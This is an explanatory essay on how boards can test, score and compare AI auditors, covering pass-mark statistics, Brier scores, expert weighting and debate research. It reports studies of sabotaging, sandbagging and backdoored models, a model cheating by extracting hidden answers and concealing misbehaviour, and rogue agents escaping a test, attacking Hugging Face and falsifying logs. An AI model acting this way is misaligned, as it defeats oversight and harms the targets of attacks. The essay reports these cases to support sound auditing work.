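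Anthropic's auditor had an easier job because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, whereas the builders in the sandbagging game tried to make the other team fail. A board therefore can't interpret a score of "five out of five" without knowing how hard the cases were, and it can't compare candidates that took different tests.

The automated agent on its own exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had produced clear evidence against the other two, but the summary and averages of about 2,100 test conversations obscured it. The human auditor found that evidence by reading conversations the agent had rated most worrying. A board whose auditor plans to use such agents should ask how many conversations a person will read.

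Agents make it possible to repeat a game many times. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers' agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat tools and in 58% with the best additional tool. The average success rate across all tools was 51% for the easiest type of model to audit and 22% for the hardest, and the types differed only in how the researchers had trained them.

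The scoring was generous because the agent could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. Every model also had a problem to find. A board can use such a test to compare tools, but not to learn how often an auditor raises false alarms, and an auditor who reported ten suspicions about every system would be of little use.

Human auditors also did badly in a newer test, reported in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026). They examined records of AI research without knowing whether an AI had sabotaged the experiment. They had 90 minutes, an AI-written audit report and an AI coding assistant. Finding a main problem earned three times as many points as finding a minor one, and wrong guesses lost no points.

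These games are too small to estimate how often professional auditors miss faults. Taylor and colleagues had one auditing team and ten models, including those in a practice round, and say they can give no statistical guarantees. But the games show that capable people can fail badly at finding deception, so a board should not assume that a well-qualified candidate would pass.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

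A test builder can easily plant a realistic gap in the records, because a deleted approval looks the same whether the builder or a careless employee deleted it. Security holes are also easy to make realistic, because the builder can copy one that attackers have used. Faults in a model's behaviour are harder to reproduce realistically, because they may take a different form when researchers deliberately train them into the model.

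In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that the models showed each quirk about equally often, then tried to detect it with tools that read a model's internal workings. How easily the tools found a quirk depended strongly on the training method. The tools often did worse when the researchers had blended the quirk into the model's normal training, which is probably closer to how natural faults arise. An auditor's score on conventionally planted faults could therefore overstate its ability to find natural ones.

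Planting can also make a fault unrealistically hard to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, compared two models that showed the same quirk 71% of the time. Training had damaged one so badly that it repeated itself in ordinary conversation. A tool for reading the models' internals picked up signs of the quirk less often in that model than in the other.

Nobody can predict which of these errors a given test will produce. Wang and colleagues recommend three checks, which a board can require its builder to run. The model should show the planted behaviour when it is meant to and not otherwise. It should be about as capable as it was before the extra training. Its ordinary answers and internal activity should not contain obvious traces of the planted behaviour. Directors can do a rough version of the second check themselves by chatting with the model before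 and after the extra training.

The builder can also use natural faults, such as a flaw that a developer found in an old model and never made public. These cases are realistic, but they include only faults that somebody has already found, so they can't show whether a candidate would find the kind that everyone has missed.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose an auditor has the same chance *p* of getting each case right, which means finding the fault in a faulty case or clearing a clean one. In a test of *n* cases, the chance of getting exactly *k* right is

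*C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ*

where *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* cases out of *n*. This is the binomial formula. To find the chance of passing, add up the results for every score at or above the pass mark.

If a test has ten cases and a pass mark of nine, an auditor who is right 90% of the time has about a 39% chance of getting exactly nine right (10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1) and about a 35% chance of getting all ten right (0.9¹⁰). That auditor therefore passes about 74% of the time. An auditor who is right only 60% of the time passes about 5% of the time.

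| Pass mark | Auditor who is right 90% of the time passes | Auditor who is right 60% of the time passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 out of 5 | 59% | 8% |
| 4 out of 5 | 92% | 34% |
| 9 out of 10 | 74% | 5% |
| 8 out of 10 | 93% | 17% |
| 16 out of 20 | 96% | 5% |

If a board tests candidates on five cases, it rejects four in ten good auditors when it requires a perfect score and accepts a third of the poor ones when it allows one mistake. Changing the pass mark reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while adding cases can reduce both.

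A short test is still worth having. If good and poor candidates are equally common, a perfect score on five cases raises the chance that a candidate is good from 50% to 88%, and a score of nine or more out of ten raises it to 94%. In the earlier example, a good interview raised it by only three percentage points.

A fail is weaker evidence than a pass. Of the candidates who fail the five-case test, 31% would be good auditors who had bad luck. A board that likes a candidate who narrowly failed can give that candidate five new cases and add the two scores. It should not let the second score replace the first, because a poor auditor has a 15% chance of getting a perfect score at least once in two tries.

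The board can save money by giving each candidate the cases one at a time. If the pass mark is nine out of ten, the board can stop after a second mistake without changing anyone's chance of passing, because that candidate has already failed. An auditor who is right 60% of the time would take only about five cases on average.

Testing many candidates increases the risk that a poor one passes by luck. If six poor auditors take the five-case test, the chance that at least one gets every case right is about 38%. A board with a long list of bidders should first shorten it using interviews and references, then test the remaining two or three on its cases.

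The formula also works only if the cases are separate. Ten faults in one system may provide less evidence than ten separate cases, because a candidate that never looks at the access logs will miss every fault recorded there. A candidate can also score nine out of ten with no idea how to investigate theft, if only one case involves it. A board that has only a few cases should use them to test for the one or two faults it fears most, and rely on certificates, references and scores for past forecasts for the rest.

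### Cost, old cases and coaching

Tests of model behaviour can be expensive. The auditing team in the sandbagging game spent 240 person-hours on five models. At that pace, ten models would take 480 hours, or twelve weeks' work for one person. At $150 an hour, the board would pay $72,000 per candidate, plus the builder's fee. It should pay candidates for their time, or small evaluators may not be able to take part.

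Other cases cost much less. A builder could prepare a set of release records in a few days and give copies to every candidate. In 2018, Houston spent almost $29,000 on supplies for its toxicology tests but less than $400 on supplies for each other section's tests. Staff time was the larger commitment, and Hundl and colleagues suggest that a laboratory needs at least two full-time staff for such a programme.

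The six companies in the White House accord could share the cost by paying one independent body to build cases for all of them. Laboratories already buy tests this way. In 2018, Houston paid outside suppliers between $1,765 and $8,262 per section for its open tests. An AI test would cost more to build, but the builder could use it to test many candidates before it went out of date.

A company that has to hire its auditor by 31 December 2026 has no time to build a good test first. It could sign a contract in December that makes the rest of the work conditional on passing a test early in 2027 and lets the company leave if the auditor fails. In the meantime, testing candidates on a few release records with missing approvals would be better than no test.

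Many test cases, including the AuditBench models, are public. They are good for practice, but a candidate may have studied the answers, which makes them a poor basis for hiring. Even secret cases become outdated as models change. The candidate's tools change too. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) recommends recording the version of every AI agent and prompt used in an audit and evaluating them regularly. A score from March may not apply in October if the auditor has replaced its main agent, so the board should ask for a new test after any major change.

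Candidates may also learn to pass the test without getting better at the job. If every builder hides faults in the same few places, training courses will teach people to look there. Brundage and colleagues' warning about checkbox auditing applies here. The board can publish the kinds of faults it tests for while keeping the cases secret and changing where the faults are each time. Some coaching is harmless, because an auditor who practises finding missing approvals until it can find them anywhere has learned part of the job.

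### Who vouches for the test builder

Whoever builds a test can make mistakes that look like the candidate's. In Houston, an analyst reported methamphetamine and cocaine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine. The analyst was right, because the quality division had contaminated the sample while preparing it. Another test used a cigarette with too little of the drug PCP on it for anyone to detect.

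Taylor and colleagues required their builders to prove that each sandbagging model was faulty by showing that it could do at least ten percentage points better on some task than it did in the tests. Clean models could be no more than five points worse than the models they came from. A board can check these rules more easily than a builder's reputation, because a second specialist can repeat the measurements.

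The second specialist should come from a different organisation and should try some of the cases before seeing the answers. A fault may be too obscure to tell candidates apart if two respected specialists can't find it even with unlimited time, and it is too easy if everyone finds it in ten minutes.

Without any technical knowledge, the board can also check the test itself by giving the same cases to a few people who know computers but have never audited an AI model. If they score as well as the candidates, the test isn't measuring the skill the board wants to buy.

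## Scoring what auditors have said before

A known-answer test shows what a candidate can do on cases that the board's specialist chose, while the candidate's old reports come from real work, done under deadlines and while dealing with a developer. Goldman thought a track record might be a layperson's best evidence about an expert. To turn old reports into a track record, somebody has to pick out the claims that events could have proved wrong and then find out what happened.

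An auditor's past claim can be scored if it was specific enough to turn out false, the auditor made it on a known date before the outcome, and a non-expert can now look up the outcome.

### A usable claim and a vague one

METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, contains both kinds. It was published on 19 November 2025. METR rates models by their "50% time horizon". A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert two hours. The new model's horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. METR extended the trend in OpenAI's models and gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. A director who has never written code could note that figure and compare it with the latest one in April.

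METR also concluded that the risk of an AI takeover from OpenAI's agents over the next six months, if progress stayed on trend, was "very low", but it didn't give a probability. No takeover happened, which is what we would expect whether the risk was one in a hundred or one in a million, so a director can't give METR much credit for the conclusion.

Some claims lack even a date. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is about rogue deployments, meaning groups of AI agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR expected them to become substantially harder to stop "in the coming months". A usable version might have read, "There is a 30% chance that by 30 September 2026 one of these four companies will report that agents ran for over a day without its knowledge."

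### How some recent claims turned out

METR's ceiling of 13 hours 25 minutes seems to have held. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, at about 11.3 hours. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The 11.3-hour estimate follows METR's standard rule of counting cheating as failure. Counting those attempts as successes would raise it above 270 hours, and excluding them would raise it to 71 hours. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. METR also meant the ceiling to cover models that OpenAI had built but not released, which outsiders can't check.

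Even a clear success would earn only a little credit, because METR set the ceiling so high that it calculated only a 2.5% chance of exceeding it. The ceiling was also about five times the horizon of the model METR had just tested.

The measurement method also changed in the meantime. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A 20% cut reduces 14 hours to about 11, enough to move a result from above the ceiling to below it. An auditor who makes a numerical forecast should therefore name the version of the test that will settle it.

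A clear forecast can also become hard to score if the test it relies on stops being reliable. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest time horizon that any model would have by the end of the year. Her middle estimate was 24 hours, with a 60% chance of a figure between about 15 and 40. The next month, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Cotra, 2026) she called her software forecasts "much too conservative" and guessed over 100 hours. Her original forecast was clear, but METR may be unable to score it because, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are getting harder to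 measure.

The most awkward claim also comes from METR's June assessment. OpenAI had noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and had told METR. METR called this "a reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment", because OpenAI would probably notice worse tendencies too. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI agents had broken out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the investigations that followed. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and 700 of them worked on the attack. Cotra helped investigate, and *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things she had been very wrong about beforehand, including the number of agents and their attempts to falsify their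 own logs.

Nobody can settle whether the attack proved METR wrong, because METR had not said what would count as a failure. A critic could say that OpenAI's safeguards failed on just the kind of behaviour that METR expected them to catch. A defender could reply that the agents were trying to cheat on a test rather than gain power, and that METR had warned in the same assessment that models might learn to evade monitoring. A board should leave a claim unscored if the evaluator never defined failure, but it can ask the evaluator what it would write differently now.

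### The Brier score

Forecasts that come with probabilities need a fairer mark than right or wrong. An auditor who gave an event a 90% chance deserves more credit when it happens than one who gave it 60%, and more blame when it doesn't. The Brier score does this with one line of arithmetic:

*Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²*

The forecast is a probability between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Some writers subtract the score from 1 to make higher better, so a board should check which version a bidder is quoting.

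Here are two invented auditors who made the same five forecasts about a developer's next six months.

| Event | Happened? | Auditor A | A's penalty | Auditor B | B's penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An outsider publishes a way round the model's safeguards | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| The company misses its own deadline for a security repair | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 60% | 0.16 |
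| The company withdraws a model for safety reasons | No | 10% | 0.01 | 40% | 0.16 |
| A rival laboratory disproves one of the company's safety claims | No | 20% | 0.04 | 40% | 0.16 |
| The company discloses a break-in | Yes | 10% | 0.81 | 40% | 0.36 |
| **Average** | | | **0.18** | | **0.20** |

Both auditors favored the actual outcome four times out of five, so they tie on a simple count. Auditor A scored much better on the first four events but lost nearly all of that lead by being confidently wrong about the break-in. If A had given the break-in a 5% chance instead of 10%, the two scores would have been almost equal. Five forecasts are far too few to say who is better.

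Exaggerating confidence raises an auditor's expected penalty under this rule. An auditor who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening can expect an average penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.30 for saying it is certain.

The choice of questions matters as much as the scoring formula. The best forecasts to score are about the audit itself, because predicting a break-in takes a different skill from finding the security flaw that allowed it. An auditor can write beside each finding how likely the company's engineers are to reproduce it, such as "90%", and the engineers will know within days whether they can. Candidates should also answer the same questions so that their scores can be compared. Huang notes in *Track Records* that a top scientist who takes on only very hard problems may have a worse record than a weaker colleague.

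Huang's main result comes from a computer simulation in which simulated scientists estimated how often a biased coin lands heads, and everyone could see everyone else's record of predictions. When they adopted some of the views of whoever had the best record so far, they ended up less accurate and worse at recognising their real experts than when they relied only on their own tosses. This happened because they settled too early on the opinions of a few people. AI evaluators who read one another's reports could do the same, so a board should collect each bidder's forecasts privately, before any bidder has seen the others'.

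### Cooke's classical model

Many audit questions call for a quantity rather than a yes or no, such as how many hours a skilled attacker would need to reach the model's weights. Roger Cooke and colleagues developed a way of scoring experts on such questions, which Cooke called the *classical model*.

The organiser mixes the questions that matter with "seed" questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the seed questions, but the organiser knows them or soon will. A seed question for AI auditors might be, "In how many of 500 attempts did this attack get past the safeguards?" Each expert answers with a range, such as one they are 90% sure contains the true value, and gets two scores.

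*Calibration*, which Cooke now prefers to call statistical accuracy, measures whether the ranges contain the truth as often as they should. If two of an expert's ten answers fall outside 90% ranges, that isn't alarming, because a perfectly calibrated expert would miss at least that many about 26% of the time. If seven fall outside, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, because a perfectly calibrated expert would have only about a nine in a million chance of missing that many or more.

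*Informativeness* measures how narrow an auditor's ranges are. An auditor who gives a range of 0 to 500 for every answer will never be wrong, but the ranges are too wide to be useful.

The organiser multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and ignores experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off. The weights determine how much each expert contributes to the combined answer on the questions that matter.

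Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested this on 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. Each had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. Weighting by performance beat a plain average in 32 of the 33, but that comparison favored performance weighting because it used the same questions to set and judge the weights. They therefore set the weights on 80% of the seed questions and judged them on the rest. Performance weighting won in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of 26 or more wins would be about one in a thousand.

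The weighted answers did better than the plain average because they were more precise. They were about twice as informative, but their calibration was only about 75% as good. A board that mainly fears overconfidence might reasonably prefer the plain average.

Cooke was testing his own method, and other researchers who checked it on earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions. The test also had to rely on seed questions, because the true answers to the questions clients cared about rarely became known. Even so, the studies are a good argument for checking experts. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, even though organisations had picked them for their expertise.

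### Weighting experts by their past losses

A regulator may have several evaluators' estimates of the same risk and no idea whom to believe. Herrmann (2022), in *Prediction with expert advice*, proposes that it should not pick one. It can average them, giving each expert a weight that shrinks as the expert's mistakes add up. The method comes from machine learning:

*weight = exp(−η × past loss)*

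The past loss is the expert's total penalty so far, such as the sum of the penalties in a Brier table. The number η (eta) sets how quickly a bad record reduces an expert's influence. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives that expert's percentage.

With η = 0.5, an evaluator with a past loss of 2 gets a weight of exp(−1), or 0.368. One with a past loss of 5 gets exp(−2.5), or 0.082. Dividing each weight by their sum gives shares of about 82% and 18%. If the first evaluator now puts the chance of a serious incident at 10% and the second puts it at 60%, the regulator should use 0.82 × 10% + 0.18 × 60%, or about 19%.

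Auditors A and B, whose total penalties were 0.91 and 1.00, would get 51% and 49%. The method rightly makes little distinction between them after only five forecasts.

The method comes with a mathematical guarantee. If each penalty has an upper limit, as it does with the Brier score, and the user adjusts η suitably over time, then the user's average loss will be no worse than the best expert's plus an amount proportional to

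*√(ln M / T)*

where *M* is the number of experts and *T* the number of forecasts. This holds for any sequence of events, however unlucky. The extra amount shrinks slowly, because the user needs four times as many forecasts to halve it. A regulator with three evaluators and hundreds of forecasts would do nearly as well as if it had known from the start whom to trust, but one with ten forecasts can't count on that. And if all three evaluators are poor, the guarantee only promises a result about as poor as the best of them.

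The user also has to learn the outcomes. Nobody can ever assign a loss to the claim "this model would not deceive its users under any circumstances", so the method can't help with the claims a board would most like to check.

Acting on a forecast can also hide its outcome. If an auditor gives a model an 80% chance of causing a serious incident and the board cancels the release, nobody will find out whether the model would have caused one. Scoring the forecast as a false alarm would penalize the auditor for a useful warning. Herrmann suggests asking for two forecasts, one if the board releases the model and one if it cancels. The board can then score the forecast that matches its decision and leave the other unscored.

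A company that hires only one auditor can't average several auditors' findings, but it can use the same losses to rank the bidders. Herrmann also calls for experts to register their predictions on a public platform and points to Metaculus, a forecasting website, as proof that this can work. AI evaluators could start registering their predictions now at little cost.

### Why a record without disasters says little

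A bidder's claim that none of its clients has had a catastrophe is weak evidence of good auditing when catastrophes are rare. If a catastrophe followed 1% of audits in which the auditor did no work, an auditor who signed twenty such reports would still have about an 82% chance of a clean record (0.99²⁰).

If useless auditors like that one and auditors that prevent every disaster are equally common, twenty audits without a disaster raise the chance that a bidder is the good kind from 50% to only 55%. The useless auditor would need to sign about 300 reports before its chance of a spotless record fell to 5%, and no AI evaluator has done close to that many comparable audits.

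A disaster is better evidence about an auditor than the absence of a disaster, but it is not conclusive. A careful auditor can be unlucky, and the fault may have been outside the scope the client paid for. The board should check whether the auditor's report mentioned the weakness.

### What to count instead

Faults are far more common than disasters, so they give a board more to go on.

| What to count | Where to look | How it misleads |
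| --- | --- | --- |
| Faults the auditor found and the developer confirmed | Published reports, and calls to the developer's engineers | Careless clients have more faults to find, and trivial findings swell the total |
| Faults that others found later | Incident reports, later audits and outside research | The fault may be newer than the audit or outside its scope, or nobody may have looked |
| Corrections the auditor published | Its website and revised reports | Having none may mean no mistakes, or none admitted |

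Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak (a general method of getting past a model's safeguards) in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A finding like this is easy to credit because the developer can confirm it by trying the method.

The first two counts are most useful together. If an auditor found 12 serious faults in a set of systems and others later found 4 more that had been there all along, it reported at most 75% of the serious faults, since some may still be undiscovered. A fault that others find later counts against the auditor whether it overlooked the fault or left it out to please the client. Unlike the result of a known-answer test, this figure therefore reflects independence as well as competence.

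A board should read an auditor's corrections rather than count them. METR's log of time horizons lists the March 2026 mistake by date, and METR then published a long search for other weaknesses in the same measurements. It found, for example, that excluding tasks that were already public would cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7. METR asked Anthropic, which said it had not trained on those tasks. An evaluator that volunteers a result like this about its best-known measure probably doesn't habitually hide mistakes. A board should be more worried by a correction that appeared only after a journalist called.

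### Gaps in the record

Many bidders will have almost no record. Even METR's record is short. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists only 15 evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026. A board should treat a new firm as unknown rather than bad, and give more weight to its test results. The board can also start building a record immediately. A company that hires an auditor in December could have each bidder make ten forecasts that come due by the end of March, and use the scores when it decides whether to renew the contract.

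People take their skill with them when they change jobs. If the three researchers who found most of the faults an audit firm reported have left, the firm's record reflects a team it no longer has, and a start-up founded by those three may deserve some credit for that record. This is easier to trace when reports name the people who worked on them. METR credits eleven people for its November update on capabilities, but its summary of its Claude Opus 5.5 evaluation (METR, 2026) lists only the organisation as author. A board should ask each bidder which of its proposed staff worked on which past reports, and confirm the answer with the client for each report.

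Confidentiality is a harder problem, because it can make the published record look better than the full one. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed none of the later report's conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on private information. Anthropic could edit METR's summary on Claude Opus 5.5 before METR signed off on it. The four companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* could not veto the whole report, but each could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information. METR also admits that it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor important to the conclusions.

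METR deserves credit for disclosing this, and a board should ask other bidders for the same information. It can ask how many of their reports clients have blocked or cut, and whether past clients will let one director read the originals under a confidentiality agreement. For future work, an auditor can leave a dated, sealed copy of its forecasts with an outside lawyer. Once the outcomes are known, the lawyer can confirm the score without publishing the report.

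An auditor's good record on one kind of risk may also be little evidence of its reliability on another. METR's forecast of OpenAI's software abilities seems to have been accurate, while its reassurance about OpenAI's ability to catch misbehaviour looked doubtful within weeks. METR had said that its June tests focused on what the model could do rather than on its alignment. A board should score an auditor separately on each fault on its list, even if most of the scores are left blank, and should not count success at measuring programming skill towards the score for monitoring.

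## Consulting other experts and hearing them disagree

Even after a board has tested its candidates and scored their past forecasts, it will have no scores for some faults on its list. A company that has to sign a contract this month may have almost none. It will have to ask experts what they think of the candidates, and many of those experts will already have talked to one another.

### What a second opinion adds

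Suppose a board has no idea whether a candidate can find security holes, so it puts the chance at 50%. Adviser A, who is right about such questions 80% of the time, says that the candidate can. The chance is now 80%. Adviser B, who is equally good, looks into the matter separately and agrees. Two such advisers are both right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). When they agree, the chance that they are right is therefore

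*0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 94%*

If B just repeats what A says, they agree whether A is right or wrong, so the chance that they are right stays at 80%, even if fifty more people repeat A's answer. Most advisers fall somewhere between copying and judging independently. If B copies A half the time and judges separately the rest of the time, their agreement raises the chance to about 86%.

Goldman's point about a guru's followers also applies to people who follow an expert only some of the time. If expert B is as likely to go along with expert A's mistakes as with A's correct opinions, B's agreement adds no evidence that A is right, even if B goes along with A only 40% of the time.

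B's opinion does add something if B worked from different evidence, such as a separate experiment, or if B heard A's reasons, looked for objections that A had missed and found that they failed. A director can ask B, "What did you run or read yourself?" and "What was the best objection you considered?"

A minority can also have the better evidence. Suppose five people recommend one candidate because they all read the same evaluator's report, while two people who each investigated separately recommend another. If the evaluator and the two investigators are each right 80% of the time, there is an 80% chance that the two investigators are right.

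### A small field

Independent opinions are hard to find in AI safety. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) studies how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Its ten authors came from six organisations, including Anthropic, Redwood Research and University College London. A director who asked one person at each of those three about this research could easily end up asking three of its authors. The paper's acknowledgements also mention funding from Anthropic, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for researchers.

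Shared methods can matter as much as shared employers. Five evaluators who all rely on one public test will be right only as often as the test is, say 80% of the time. Five who used separate, equally accurate methods and agreed would be right about 99.9% of the time.

A board can list each adviser's employers over the past five years, main funders and preferred tests, then group advisers who have these in common and count the groups rather than the people. When two advisers share a funder, the board has good reason to ask how each reached an opinion, though the shared funder doesn't prove that they copy each other. A friendship between advisers can be a reason to ask too.

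It can be worth asking someone from outside the field, even if that person is less accurate. If an outsider who is right only 65% of the time, but judges independently, agreed with A, the chance that A is right would rise from 80% to 88%. Agreement from an insider who copies A half the time would raise it to 86%. The outsider has to do better than chance, however, and in Collins's experiment with physicists, one of the two markers from other specialties did little better than guessing.

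### A technical adviser with no stake

The board's main adviser should have recent experience examining AI models or developers' controls. The adviser should not work for the developer, a bidder or a bidder's competitor, and should agree not to take work from the winning bidder for at least a year. The fee should be the same whichever bidder the adviser prefers.

In a field this small, the board may find nobody who meets all these conditions. It should then choose someone whose ties it knows about and can allow for. For example, if a bidder's former employee criticises its methods, the criticism probably deserves more weight than praise from the same person would.

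"Whom should we hire?" is a poor question, because the directors can't check the answer. These are better:

- Which faults on our list would each candidate's plan miss?
- Which people on each team have done this work before, and how do you know?
- Can you show us a weakness in one of each candidate's old reports?
- How sure are you of each answer, as a percentage?
- With whom have you discussed the candidates?

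The board can also test the adviser. It could collect four pairs of old audit reports, where one report in each pair missed a fault that later became public, and remove the names. The adviser then says which report in each pair is weaker, and why. Someone who guesses will get all four right one time in 16. An adviser who remembers the incidents could also get them right without any skill, so the reasons matter more than the score.

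If the board can afford two advisers, it should send both the same questions and collect written answers before either sees the other's. It should not tell them which candidate it prefers. The advisers can talk afterwards, and if one of them changes an answer, the board should keep both versions and ask why.

### References from clients and critics

An auditor with ten past clients, seven of them unhappy, can still supply three good references. The board should therefore ask for the whole client list and choose whom to call. If confidentiality agreements prevent the auditor from sharing the full list, it can at least say how many clients it left out.

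A client may be satisfied because the auditor found very little, so it helps to call both the executive who signed the contract and an engineer who had to fix the faults, separately. The board can ask which finding the company least wanted to hear, and what happened to that finding between the draft and the final report. It can also ask what the auditor found that the company's staff had not known. A specific account, such as "They delayed our release by two weeks, and they were right," is better evidence than general praise.

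The board should also look for critics, such as clients who changed auditors, former employees and researchers who have published objections. Some will have grudges or competing businesses, so the board should ask each for a claim that somebody else can check, such as "they used test questions that were already public", rather than a general complaint like "nobody takes them seriously". The board can then put the claim to the candidate without naming the critic. It should do the same with every serious criticism of every candidate, so that no candidate faces a harder interview just because its critics are more vocal.

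### Hearing rival experts together

Courts have a lot of experience with experts who disagree. Traditionally, each side calls its own expert, and the experts testify separately. The Federal Court of Australia's *Using the "Hot Tub"* cites a 1999 survey in which 35% of Australian judges named bias as the most serious problem with expert evidence. *Merton and the Hot Tub* (Edmond, 2009) says that worries about this kind of bias led senior judges to change the rules.

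Australian courts developed a procedure in which opposing experts testify together. Its formal name is concurrent expert evidence, but lawyers often call it "hot-tubbing". England and Wales adopted formal rules for it in April 2013. The Civil Justice Council's *Concurrent Expert Evidence and 'Hot-Tubbing' in English Litigation Since the 'Jackson Reforms'* (2016) describes how the judge-led version works:

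1. The experts write a joint statement of where they agree and disagree.
2. The judge or the parties turn the disagreements into an agenda.
3. The judge takes one issue at a time, asks each expert about it and may let them question each other.
4. The lawyers ask about anything that is still unclear.
5. The judge may summarise each expert's position and ask the experts to correct it.

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales, surveyed people who had used the procedure.

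| Share who agreed that it… | Judges | Lawyers | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| improved the quality of the evidence | 83% | 84% | 60% |
| helped the court decide disputed issues | 100% | 94% | 71% |
| saved time at the hearing | 100% | 56% | 73% |
| saved the parties money | 33% | 28% | 45% |

These are opinions, and nobody checked whether judges decided more cases correctly. A judge can find evidence clearer and still believe the wrong expert. Of the experts, 44% said they testified more neutrally this way and 42% said they did not. Some lawyers thought judges found it harder to spot a coached expert, and one expert warned about pairing a "shrinking violet" with somebody outspoken.

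The Civil Justice Council's proposed note for expert witnesses says that courts are very unlikely to use joint hearings to settle a serious challenge to an expert's competence, independence or credibility, which are the qualities a board wants to assess when choosing an auditor. A joint hearing is therefore more suitable for disputes over method, such as whether an auditor can find a missing sign-off without access to the logs.

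For such a dispute, the joint statement is probably the most useful part to copy, because it saves the directors from hearing an argument about points everyone agrees on. The directors can also alternate who answers first and skip the opening statements, which two judges interviewed by the Civil Justice Council thought could make experts come across as advocates.

### What experiments on debate have found

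AI researchers have tested whether hearing both sides makes laypeople more accurate. They hope people could supervise very capable AI systems by having two systems argue and then deciding which one is right.

Khan and colleagues asked human judges questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. Two AI models that had read the story argued for different answers over three rounds, and the judges then chose the right answer 88% of the time. When the judges could instead question a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time, they were right 78% of the time. With no help, they were right 60% of the time.

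AI judges became more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a lone adviser was. A persuasive adviser is therefore more dangerous when nobody argues the other side. The result with a lone adviser is less worrying for a board that hires an honest one, since an honest adviser does not pick a side at random.

The debaters could also quote the story, and software marked each quotation that matched the text. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence like this, because otherwise a debater could invent a story that fits the wrong answer. Their judges were also trained, and the researchers kept only 21 of the 30 they recruited.

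Later results have been less encouraging. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debates about Covid-19. Accuracy rose by 15.2% among people with mainstream beliefs but by only 4.7% among sceptics, even though they had more mistakes to correct. A director who is already sure that the company's models are harmless may likewise learn less from a debate than a colleague who isn't.

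Carro, Mester and colleagues (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026) gave people two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical topic and asked which was true. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while talking to a single AI adviser left accuracy at about 50%. The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but the people who read debates had started below chance, so random guessing would have produced more than half of that improvement. An accuracy of 58% is also far too low for a board to rely on.

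People can also be swayed by style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

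This is consistent with the finding that persuasive debaters can help, because Khan and colleagues made both sides more persuasive, while Liu and colleagues gave the trick to only one side. A debate is most likely to help directors when both experts know more than the directors do, are about equally good at arguing, and must show evidence that somebody can verify.

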